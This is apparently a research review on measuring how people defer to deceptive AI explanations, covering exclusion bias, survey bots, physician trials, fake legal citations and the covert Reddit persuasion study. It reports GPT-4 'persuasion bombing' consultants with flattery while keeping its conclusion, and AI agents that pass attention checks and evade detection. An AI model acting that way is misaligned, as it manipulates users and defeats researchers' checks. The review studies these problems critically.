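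In one of the experiments, on trust in government, participants took an attention check before the treatment. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations among those who passed and 0.08 among those who failed, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The difference by device was clearer, with an effect of 0.52 among people on computers or tablets and −0.04 among people on phones. But phone users may differ from the others in more than attention.

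None of these experiments involved advice from an AI. No published experiment seems to report deference to an AI's false claims separately for attentive and inattentive participants. Unlike someone who skips a news story, someone who skips an AI's explanation may still see a verdict to copy, such as "This is TRUE", so the survey results can't show how inattention affects deference to an AI.

The closest evidence comes from Spillner and colleagues, who compared the accuracy of final choices by how long people spent on the AI's suggestion:

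| Time before final choice | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Under 2 seconds | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 66.8% |

The fastest answers were at least as accurate as the slowest, and Spillner and colleagues conclude that hurried participants were still taking the task seriously. Participants' first choices, made before they saw the AI's suggestions, support this, since about 65% were correct at every speed. But the AI was right on 11 of the 15 tasks, so anyone who copied every suggestion would have scored 73%, and accuracy alone can't distinguish quick judgment from copying.

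People also spent an estimated 46% less time on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with their first choice. If people judging headlines do the same, someone who rightly doubts a false headline will skim an honest explanation and read a deceptive one more closely. Deceptive explanations could then be more persuasive because they contradict the reader, rather than because of anything special about deceptive text. This would presumably happen outside the laboratory too.

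### How exclusions can create an effect

Dropping inattentive people may reduce dilution. It is safe if the attention check comes before the treatment, because the treatment then can't affect who passes, and the remaining groups are still comparable. However, the result describes only people who pass such checks.

Excluding participants based on a check placed after the treatment can undo the random assignment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrated this with a biography of a Colorado judge. Some participants also read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who then placed the judge's politics close to their own, the endorsement appeared to raise support by 0.26 points.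 The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who saw the judge's politics as close to their own were more conservative in the endorsement group than in the other group.

Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. In about a quarter of them, researchers dropped or selected participants based on something measured after the treatment.

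Excluding participants who fail a check can bias the results even when failure rates are equal across groups. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons and asked participants afterward what they had read. In two of the groups, 6.4% and 7.5% failed. Women made up 25% of those who failed in one group and 64% in the other, so excluding everyone who failed would have removed different kinds of people from each group.

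An invented example shows how the same problem could produce a false gap between deceptive and honest explanations. Half of the participants are trusting and move 1.0 point toward the AI's verdict, while the other half are skeptical and move 0.2. Both kinds of explanation work equally well, so the average shift is 0.6 for each. Each participant reads one explanation and then answers a recall question about it. In the deceptive group, 20% fail the question, all of them skeptics who gave up on a text that looked like nonsense. In the honest group, 20% fail, all of them trusting people who accepted the verdict and skimmed the reasons. After everyone who failed is excluded, the average shift is 0.7 for deceptive explanations and 0.5 for honest ones.

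The risk is smaller when each participant sees both kinds of explanation, as in the MIT study, because excluding a person removes their answers from both sides of the comparison. The risk rises again if researchers drop individual answers, such as those given in under five seconds.

Experiments with AI still use checks of this kind. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) excluded 52 of 493 participants because they could not recall the AI's accuracy after the task. People who had disregarded the AI had less reason to remember that figure, so the rule may have made the remaining sample look more deferential. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), 65.2% of participants in one condition failed a check on what their chatbot conversation had been about. The researchers confirmed that the chatbot had followed its instructions, then accepted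 a second answer as correct for that condition only, which cut the failure rate to 34.8%. The high initial failure rate suggests that participants had understood the conversation differently than the researchers intended, not that most of them had ignored it.

People who quit partway through can cause the same bias. In the second study of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 7.9% of participants who received no warning about the AI dropped out after random assignment, compared with 11.6% of those who received the most specific warning. When the researchers left the latter group out of their main analysis, the results were nearly identical.

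### AI agents that take surveys

Researchers who rely on attention checks assume that anyone who passes is a person. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The agent could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

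To estimate how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests separated the two groups well, including measures of typing behavior and instructions that only software could read, but attention checks were not among them. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five tests ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

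An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that many sophisticated agents went unnoticed. Their reasoning depends on the current cost of running such agents, which is falling quickly.

A study funded by Prolific produced a similar ranking. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool.

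In an experiment on deceptive explanations, agents that ignored the AI's arguments would shrink the measured effect. A true net shift of 15 points would appear as 14.1 if 6% of participants were such agents, and as 8.9 if 41% were. Agents that guessed the hypothesis and confirmed it would inflate the effect. The MIT ratings were probably collected too early for agents like Westwood's to have affected them.

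Participants who consult a chatbot during the study may be a more common problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. That doesn't prove they used a chatbot, but a participant who pastes a headline into one gets a second opinion that the researcher doesn't know about.

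Survey platforms now do much of the screening. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) note that Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant's identity and behavior over time, check devices and look for anomalies across surveys. An AI agent taking a survey would have to get past these checks as well as the survey's own questions. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it.

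In *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers combine several defenses of their own, such as logging pasted text, adding form fields that only software can see and monitoring mouse movements. They warn that such measures can shut out people who use assistive technology and can invade participants' privacy.

### Does strict filtering make a study more realistic?

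Strict filtering can remove a large part of a sample. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) screened for pasted text, AI-written text, failed attention checks and poor comprehension, and kept 60% of participants in one experiment and 70% in another. Removing bots and fraudulent accounts improves almost any study, but removing people who skim is harder to justify because many real users skim too.

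Little is known about how closely people read chatbot answers at home. They probably read an answer to their question about a symptom more carefully than paid participants read an explanation of a headline they didn't choose, and read a bot's comment less carefully when scrolling past it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether their search page had included an AI summary. The researchers kept them in the main analysis, partly because the label was small and people can read a summary without noticing that an AI wrote it. Ordinary search users could easily make the same mistake.

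An experiment that excludes inattentive participants estimates the effect of reading an explanation. Estimating the effect of being shown one requires keeping every real person in the sample. If an explanation shifts readers' belief by 1.0 point, but only 30% of people scrolling a feed read it and the rest ignore it completely, the average shift is 0.3 points. People who skim may miss a false argument but still be misled by the verdict. In the MIT experiment, wrong verdicts affected belief in false headlines much more than the explanations added to them.

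### Designing for inattention

Researchers should place attention checks before random assignment and make at least one resemble the task. For example, a practice item could show an AI's explanation of an unrelated claim and ask participants what reason the AI gave. Instead of excluding those who fail, researchers could keep everyone and report deference separately for those who passed and those who failed, which would supply the comparison that is now missing.

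Researchers who exclude participants should publish the results with and without them. This matters most for checks that rely on behavior during the study, such as typing, because the treatment could affect that behavior. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a detection program flagged 92 of 1,500 participants for AI-written text, and removing them left the findings essentially unchanged.

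Reading time is more useful as an outcome than as a reason to exclude someone. Putting the AI's text on its own page lets researchers compare how long people spend on deceptive and honest explanations. Comparing fast and slow readers can't establish the effect of attention, since they may differ in other ways. Asking people to concentrate may not work. When Peyton and colleagues told 410 people that they had failed a check and should reread it carefully, only 17 passed on the second attempt. Researchers could instead make a random half of participants wait 15 seconds before they can leave the explanation, although some will look at something else while they wait.

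Researchers could also easily test the effect of the response format by giving half of the participants a slider preset to their first rating and the other half a blank scale. If deference is much higher on the blank scale, some people are probably copying the verdict to fill in the blank scale or leaving the preset slider where it is.

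## Comparing the laboratory with use outside it

Better pay rules, search access and attention checks would bring an experiment closer to ordinary use, but researchers couldn't tell from these changes how much difference remains. Psychologists and economists have compared research results with field results on other topics, and fewer studies have followed people using AI on real or realistic tasks.

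### How well laboratory effects predict field effects

*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) compared laboratory and field results on the same topics across psychology, using 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. An earlier comparison of 38 topics had found good agreement, but the results from Mitchell's larger set were more mixed. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was about 0.9 in industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, but about 0.5 in social psychology, which includes research on persuasion. Effects in social psychology also reversed direction in the field more often than effects in other subfields.

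A high correlation between laboratory and field effects means that laboratory studies are a good guide to which effects are bigger than others. But even a correlation of 0.9 is little help in estimating the size of a field effect. If every effect were exactly half as large in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would be 1.

Large laboratory effects held up better than small ones. One reason, noted by the British Psychological Society in a summary of the study, is that a small disturbance can reverse a small effect. In the quiz with Claude, the harm from false arguments was about five times as large as the deceptive-honest gap, so it is much more likely than the gap to keep its direction in ordinary use.

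DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, made a similar comparison for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reworded reminder letter. They collected all 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. On average, a nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

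Nudges show smaller effects in the real world than in published research. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Journals tend to publish statistically significant results, and a small trial can reach significance only if its measured effect happens to be large. By their estimate, then, most of the difference is not evidence that nudges work less well in the real world.

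Suppose a nudge truly raises take-up by 2 points, and many small teams test it, each with a standard error of 4 points. A result has to exceed about 7.8 points to be statistically significant. Only about 7% of the trials will find an effect that large, and if journals publish only those, the average published effect will be 9.6 points, almost five times the true effect. With a standard error of half a point, nearly every trial would reach significance and the published average would be about right.

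Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudges tested. So the artificial setting may not be the reason a field effect is much smaller than a published one. The same caution applies to the persuasive advantage of deceptive explanations, which the MIT team found in only one of its two experiments. If the first published estimates of that advantage are inflated, later studies will tend to find a smaller one even in the same setting.

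Intuition does not reliably correct for this. In the 2020 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that most of the people they asked to forecast the nudge units' results guessed too high, though nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The MIT participants read a fixed text and couldn't question it. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied people who could challenge an AI's reasoning. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies.

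When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 often defended its original answer more strongly, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". It first added statistics and supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

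The study shows that a follow-up question can prompt the AI to write several more bad explanations instead of exposing the first one. Experiments with fixed texts could therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot is to people who question it.

But the logs can't show how much the extra arguments changed consultants' minds. Walsh doesn't report how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, and nobody randomly assigned which consultants would push back. They may have pushed back hardest where GPT-4 had the most to explain. Asking for justification also tends to produce more of it, whether the original answer was right or wrong. Downes (2026) adds that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, persistently defending one brand wouldn't count as deception.

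Accounts of the study also differ on its size. Walsh describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them tried to check the answers. If so, most professionals didn't visibly question the AI, but neither Walsh nor Stackpole says this.

A related BCG experiment had a comparison group, which the logs lack. Legal Dive reported that consultants with AI were less likely than those without it to reach a correct solution on a task chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities. This is better evidence that professionals can be misled, although researchers again set the task.

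### What conversation logs leave out

AI companies hold records of far more conversations than any researcher could collect. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, published in early 2026, counted behaviors visible in nearly 10,000 conversations with Claude from one week in January, including whether users questioned Claude's reasoning or checked its facts. Users did both less often, by three to four percentage points, when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program.

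These were real users with their own questions, so nobody had told them to collaborate with the AI or paid them to finish quickly. But a user who didn't question an answer in the chat may not have believed it. Someone who thanks Claude and pastes its text straight into an email leaves the same log as someone who thanks Claude, looks up the main claim and throws the text away. Users can also test a program by running it, which doesn't show up in the chat unless the program fails.

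Researchers can also rarely tell from logs which answers were false. If users question an AI in only a small share of conversations, they may be careless, or the AI may usually be right and they may question it mainly when it is wrong. To tell these apart, researchers would have to grade the answers and compare how often users challenged the wrong ones and the right ones. This would count only the challenges visible in the logs, so to estimate deference they would also need to ask users what they did next.

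### Physicians given wrong advice

Professional training might protect people from false explanations in their own field. Researchers have tested this with physicians, mostly by planting errors in AI advice about invented or past patients.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians trained in using AI worked through diagnostic cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. There were six cases, according to Patel's newsletter summary of the trial. Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

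Those averages differ by 11.6 points. Patel reports a reduction of 14 points, presumably after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Both figures are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect accuracy in the other three cases, they must have reduced it by 23 to 28 points in the cases that contained them.

Both groups in Patel's trial had AI advice. The trial compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from the errors with the help the other group received. Patel attributes the reduction to AI exposure, but the trial had no group of physicians working without AI, so it can't show the net effect of either kind of advice.

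The same problem affects an often-cited study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
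| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since no real AI system was involved. The suggestions were also categories without written reasons, so they resemble the MIT experiment's unexplained verdicts more than its explanations.

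*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a study of 223 health professionals, incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline, and correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The factor of ten probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

These studies make it hard to dismiss the earlier experiments by arguing that crowdworkers know little about the topics they judge, but they don't establish how often AI misleads doctors at work. A physician with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague, and a mistake could harm the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized research on language models in diagnosis has used written cases or structured tasks. In that study,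 the AI made suggestions while physicians interviewed the patient, but the consultation was simulated.

### Personal advice and later decisions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a health, career or relationship issue of their choice, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

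In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice, though this was the lowest share for any level of severity. People reported following costly or hard-to-reverse advice about as often as trivial advice. Real stakes may therefore not make people as careful as the cost-benefit account of small cash bonuses predicts.

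However, 75.6% is a raw rate that includes people who had already decided to do what GPT-4o advised. The control group can't correct for this, because its members received advice about different things. Measuring the net shift would require a comparison group that thought about the same problems without a chatbot. Participants also reported their own behavior, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

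The trial's biggest limitation for this comparison is that the researchers, as a safety measure, had a second AI system check every message and had potentially harmful advice removed and rewritten before participants saw it. Only 0.09% of messages potentially contained harmful advice, so almost everyone was following advice that was at least harmless. People who follow sensible advice three times out of four might still reject bad advice. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment by Landes and colleagues on moral questions, people seldom adopted AI advice that came with poor reasons.

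*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a hospital trial in China that used medical records instead of self-reports. The trial covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits and randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot attached cautions about 90% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of cases.

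The patients' treatment changed in the same direction. Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot. If access had no effect on patients who didn't use it, the chatbot lowered the chance of a prescription by 4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27 points among those who did.

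This is stronger evidence of influence on real decisions than any of the laboratory experiments provide. It also shows how much other people can affect that influence. The effects appeared mainly among patients whose physicians said they were open to patients' input, and were largely absent where physicians emphasized their own authority. In a typical laboratory trial, participants read the AI's text and answer without anyone else involved.

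The chatbot's advice wasn't deceptive, though. It tended to be cautious about medicines, and Chen and colleagues can't say whether patients needed the prescriptions they avoided. The trial shows that AI text can affect what happens in a clinic, but not whether false text would have the same effect as true text.

### Court filings with invented cases

Court filings provide evidence about AI text that was certainly false, because some have cited cases that a chatbot invented. The consequences for the filer can be serious. In April 2026, for example, Alabama's supreme court ordered a lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the bar. These citations are also much easier to check than most news headlines, because an invented case won't appear in a legal database.

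Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the number at 712.

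These cases show that people don't always check an AI's answer, even when an error would have serious consequences and be easy to find, but they don't show how often people fail to check. The deference rate here would be the number of filings in which someone kept an invented citation, divided by the number of drafts in which an AI had invented one. Nobody knows how many such drafts there were. If 2,334 of 3,000 had reached a court with the citations still in them, the rate would be 78%. If there had been 300,000 drafts, it would be 0.8%.

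The first number is also uncertain, because Charlotin includes a case mainly when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. An invented citation doesn't appear in the database if the opposing side missed it, the parties settled or the judge didn't comment on it. Other lists use different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

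The available facts about the missing denominator can't be combined into a rate. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year before. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialized legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. Neither figure measures how many draft filings contained an invented case. Summer associates are also a poor guide to the people in the database, because Hicks writes that most of those people were representing themselves. People without a lawyer may not know how to search for a case or that a chatbot can invent one.

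Trends in the database are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. But those four figures total 1,390, while the database has grown by 1,622 cases since late December, apparently because Charlotin has kept finding older ones. The counts for recent quarters will therefore probably rise too, and the decline may turn out smaller than it looks now. If the decline is real and AI use is rising, the failure rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen faster than the number of cases.

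Charlotin says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Judges who have to deal with them may disagree. The database doesn't count filings in which people caught the error, so it can't show whether the total is large.

### Why field experiments on deception are rare

The most direct test would be to give randomly chosen chatbot users a false explanation without their knowledge and record what they do, but this would conflict with three ethical requirements.

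Researchers normally need participants' consent, but people who have just agreed to receive false answers will be on guard. Not asking would mean experimenting on people without their consent.

Researchers also have to limit harm. A planted error could do the most damage in the situations that matter most, such as medical and financial questions. Luettgau and colleagues chose not to vary how serious people's problems were or how high the stakes of the advice were, partly because doing so would have been ethically very challenging.

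Finally, researchers who mislead participants are expected to tell them the truth afterward. The MIT team could do this on the last screen of a short session. Before any correction arrives, a chatbot user may close the window, act on the false answer or repeat it to a friend, who is outside the study and will never be debriefed.

The studies with the most realistic settings tend to involve the least deception. The hospital trial used an ordinary chatbot, and the advice trial filtered out harmful messages. Researchers did plant errors in the mammogram study and the diagnostic trial, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

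### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert field experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

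The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, and the moderators informed users in April 2025. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. Comments in the most successful version earned deltas about 18% of the time. In that version, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their past posts.

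The moderators objected that users had come to the forum to talk with people and hadn't agreed to be studied. The forum's rules also prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had read each comment before posting it, to screen out harmful ones. They believed society needed to know how well such manipulation works before malicious groups used it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with old posts from the same forum without deceiving its users.

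A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance. It recommended informing participants as far as possible and following the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

The researchers' strongest argument was that malicious groups won't ask for consent, so a study of people who have consented may underestimate the danger. But that argument justifies the deception only if the data could answer the question, and for deceptive explanations they mostly couldn't. The experiment didn't compare true claims with false ones. Its known falsehoods were about who was speaking, and an invented life story can accompany a sound argument as easily as a bad one. The results therefore don't show how the effects of deceptive and honest explanations differ.

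The comparison with people was also weak. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and human comments on the forum include quick remarks that weren't meant to win a delta. The posters had invited others to change their minds, which few social media users do. A delta is a public gesture made soon after reading, and the researchers didn't check whether posters still held the new opinion a month later. Because the team withdrew the paper, other researchers can't easily reanalyze its results.

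### Designs between the laboratory and the field

One way to capture much of what the Reddit researchers wanted without hiding the study itself is to have participants make a real choice with small consequences. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to pick a book from a large catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot. Participants would receive the book but didn't know that the researchers had built in commercial promotion. The worst outcome was a less suitable book, which makes the concealment easier to defend. Book preferences aren't true or false, but the same method could work for factual claims about products, as long as participants can exchange the product they chose.

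An experiment would match ordinary use more closely if people asked their own questions. Participants could use a research version of a familiar assistant for a month, having agreed that the researchers would alter some of its answers and later reveal which ones, which ethicists call authorized deception. If 500 people each asked five factual questions a day for four weeks, altering 5% of the answers would produce about 3,500 deceptive explanations. The researchers would exclude questions on health, money, law and safety, and choose at random which of the remaining answers to alter. To measure net shifts, the assistant would give no answer to another random set of questions, and participants would do whatever they normally do without it.

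The consent form would make participants more suspicious at first. If their suspicion fades as they return to their usual habits, they should defer more to altered answers in the fourth week than in the first, and the researchers can report results for both weeks. Excluding high-stakes questions is a more lasting limitation, because the study would provide no direct evidence about them.

Researchers could study the errors that an assistant makes on its own, without planting any falsehoods. They would collect consenting users' conversations, have experts grade the answers, and ask users what they believed and did. If researchers discovered a dangerous error, they would have to warn the user promptly, which would end the observation. The comparison with laboratory results would also be harder to interpret, because an assistant tends to make mistakes on hard questions, where users are less able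 to notice them.

Debriefing participants immediately after each false answer would teach them to distrust the assistant, as feedback did for the students in the study by Jones and colleagues, but waiting a month would give false beliefs time to spread. A reasonable compromise is to correct each false answer within a few days, after a short quiz that includes the same fact among many others and doesn't mention the assistant. The quiz would measure whether participants still believe the claim without the AI's text in front of them. The correction should list the false answer beside the true one, and a second quiz can test whether it worked.

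Researchers can then follow what people do. Luettgau and colleagues showed that nearly all participants will return after two or three weeks, and Chen and colleagues showed that researchers can use records instead of relying on participants' memory. With permission, researchers could check a purchase, a booking or the final version of a document to see whether the person acted on a false claim or kept it in the text.

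Following decisions in this way requires large samples. If only 17% of people use an AI when they have access to it, the average effect of access is 17% of the AI's effect on those who use it. Detecting this smaller effect takes about 35 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An experiment that needs 300 participants when everyone reads the AI's text would need more than 10,000 if only 17% did, which is about the number of visits in the hospital trial.
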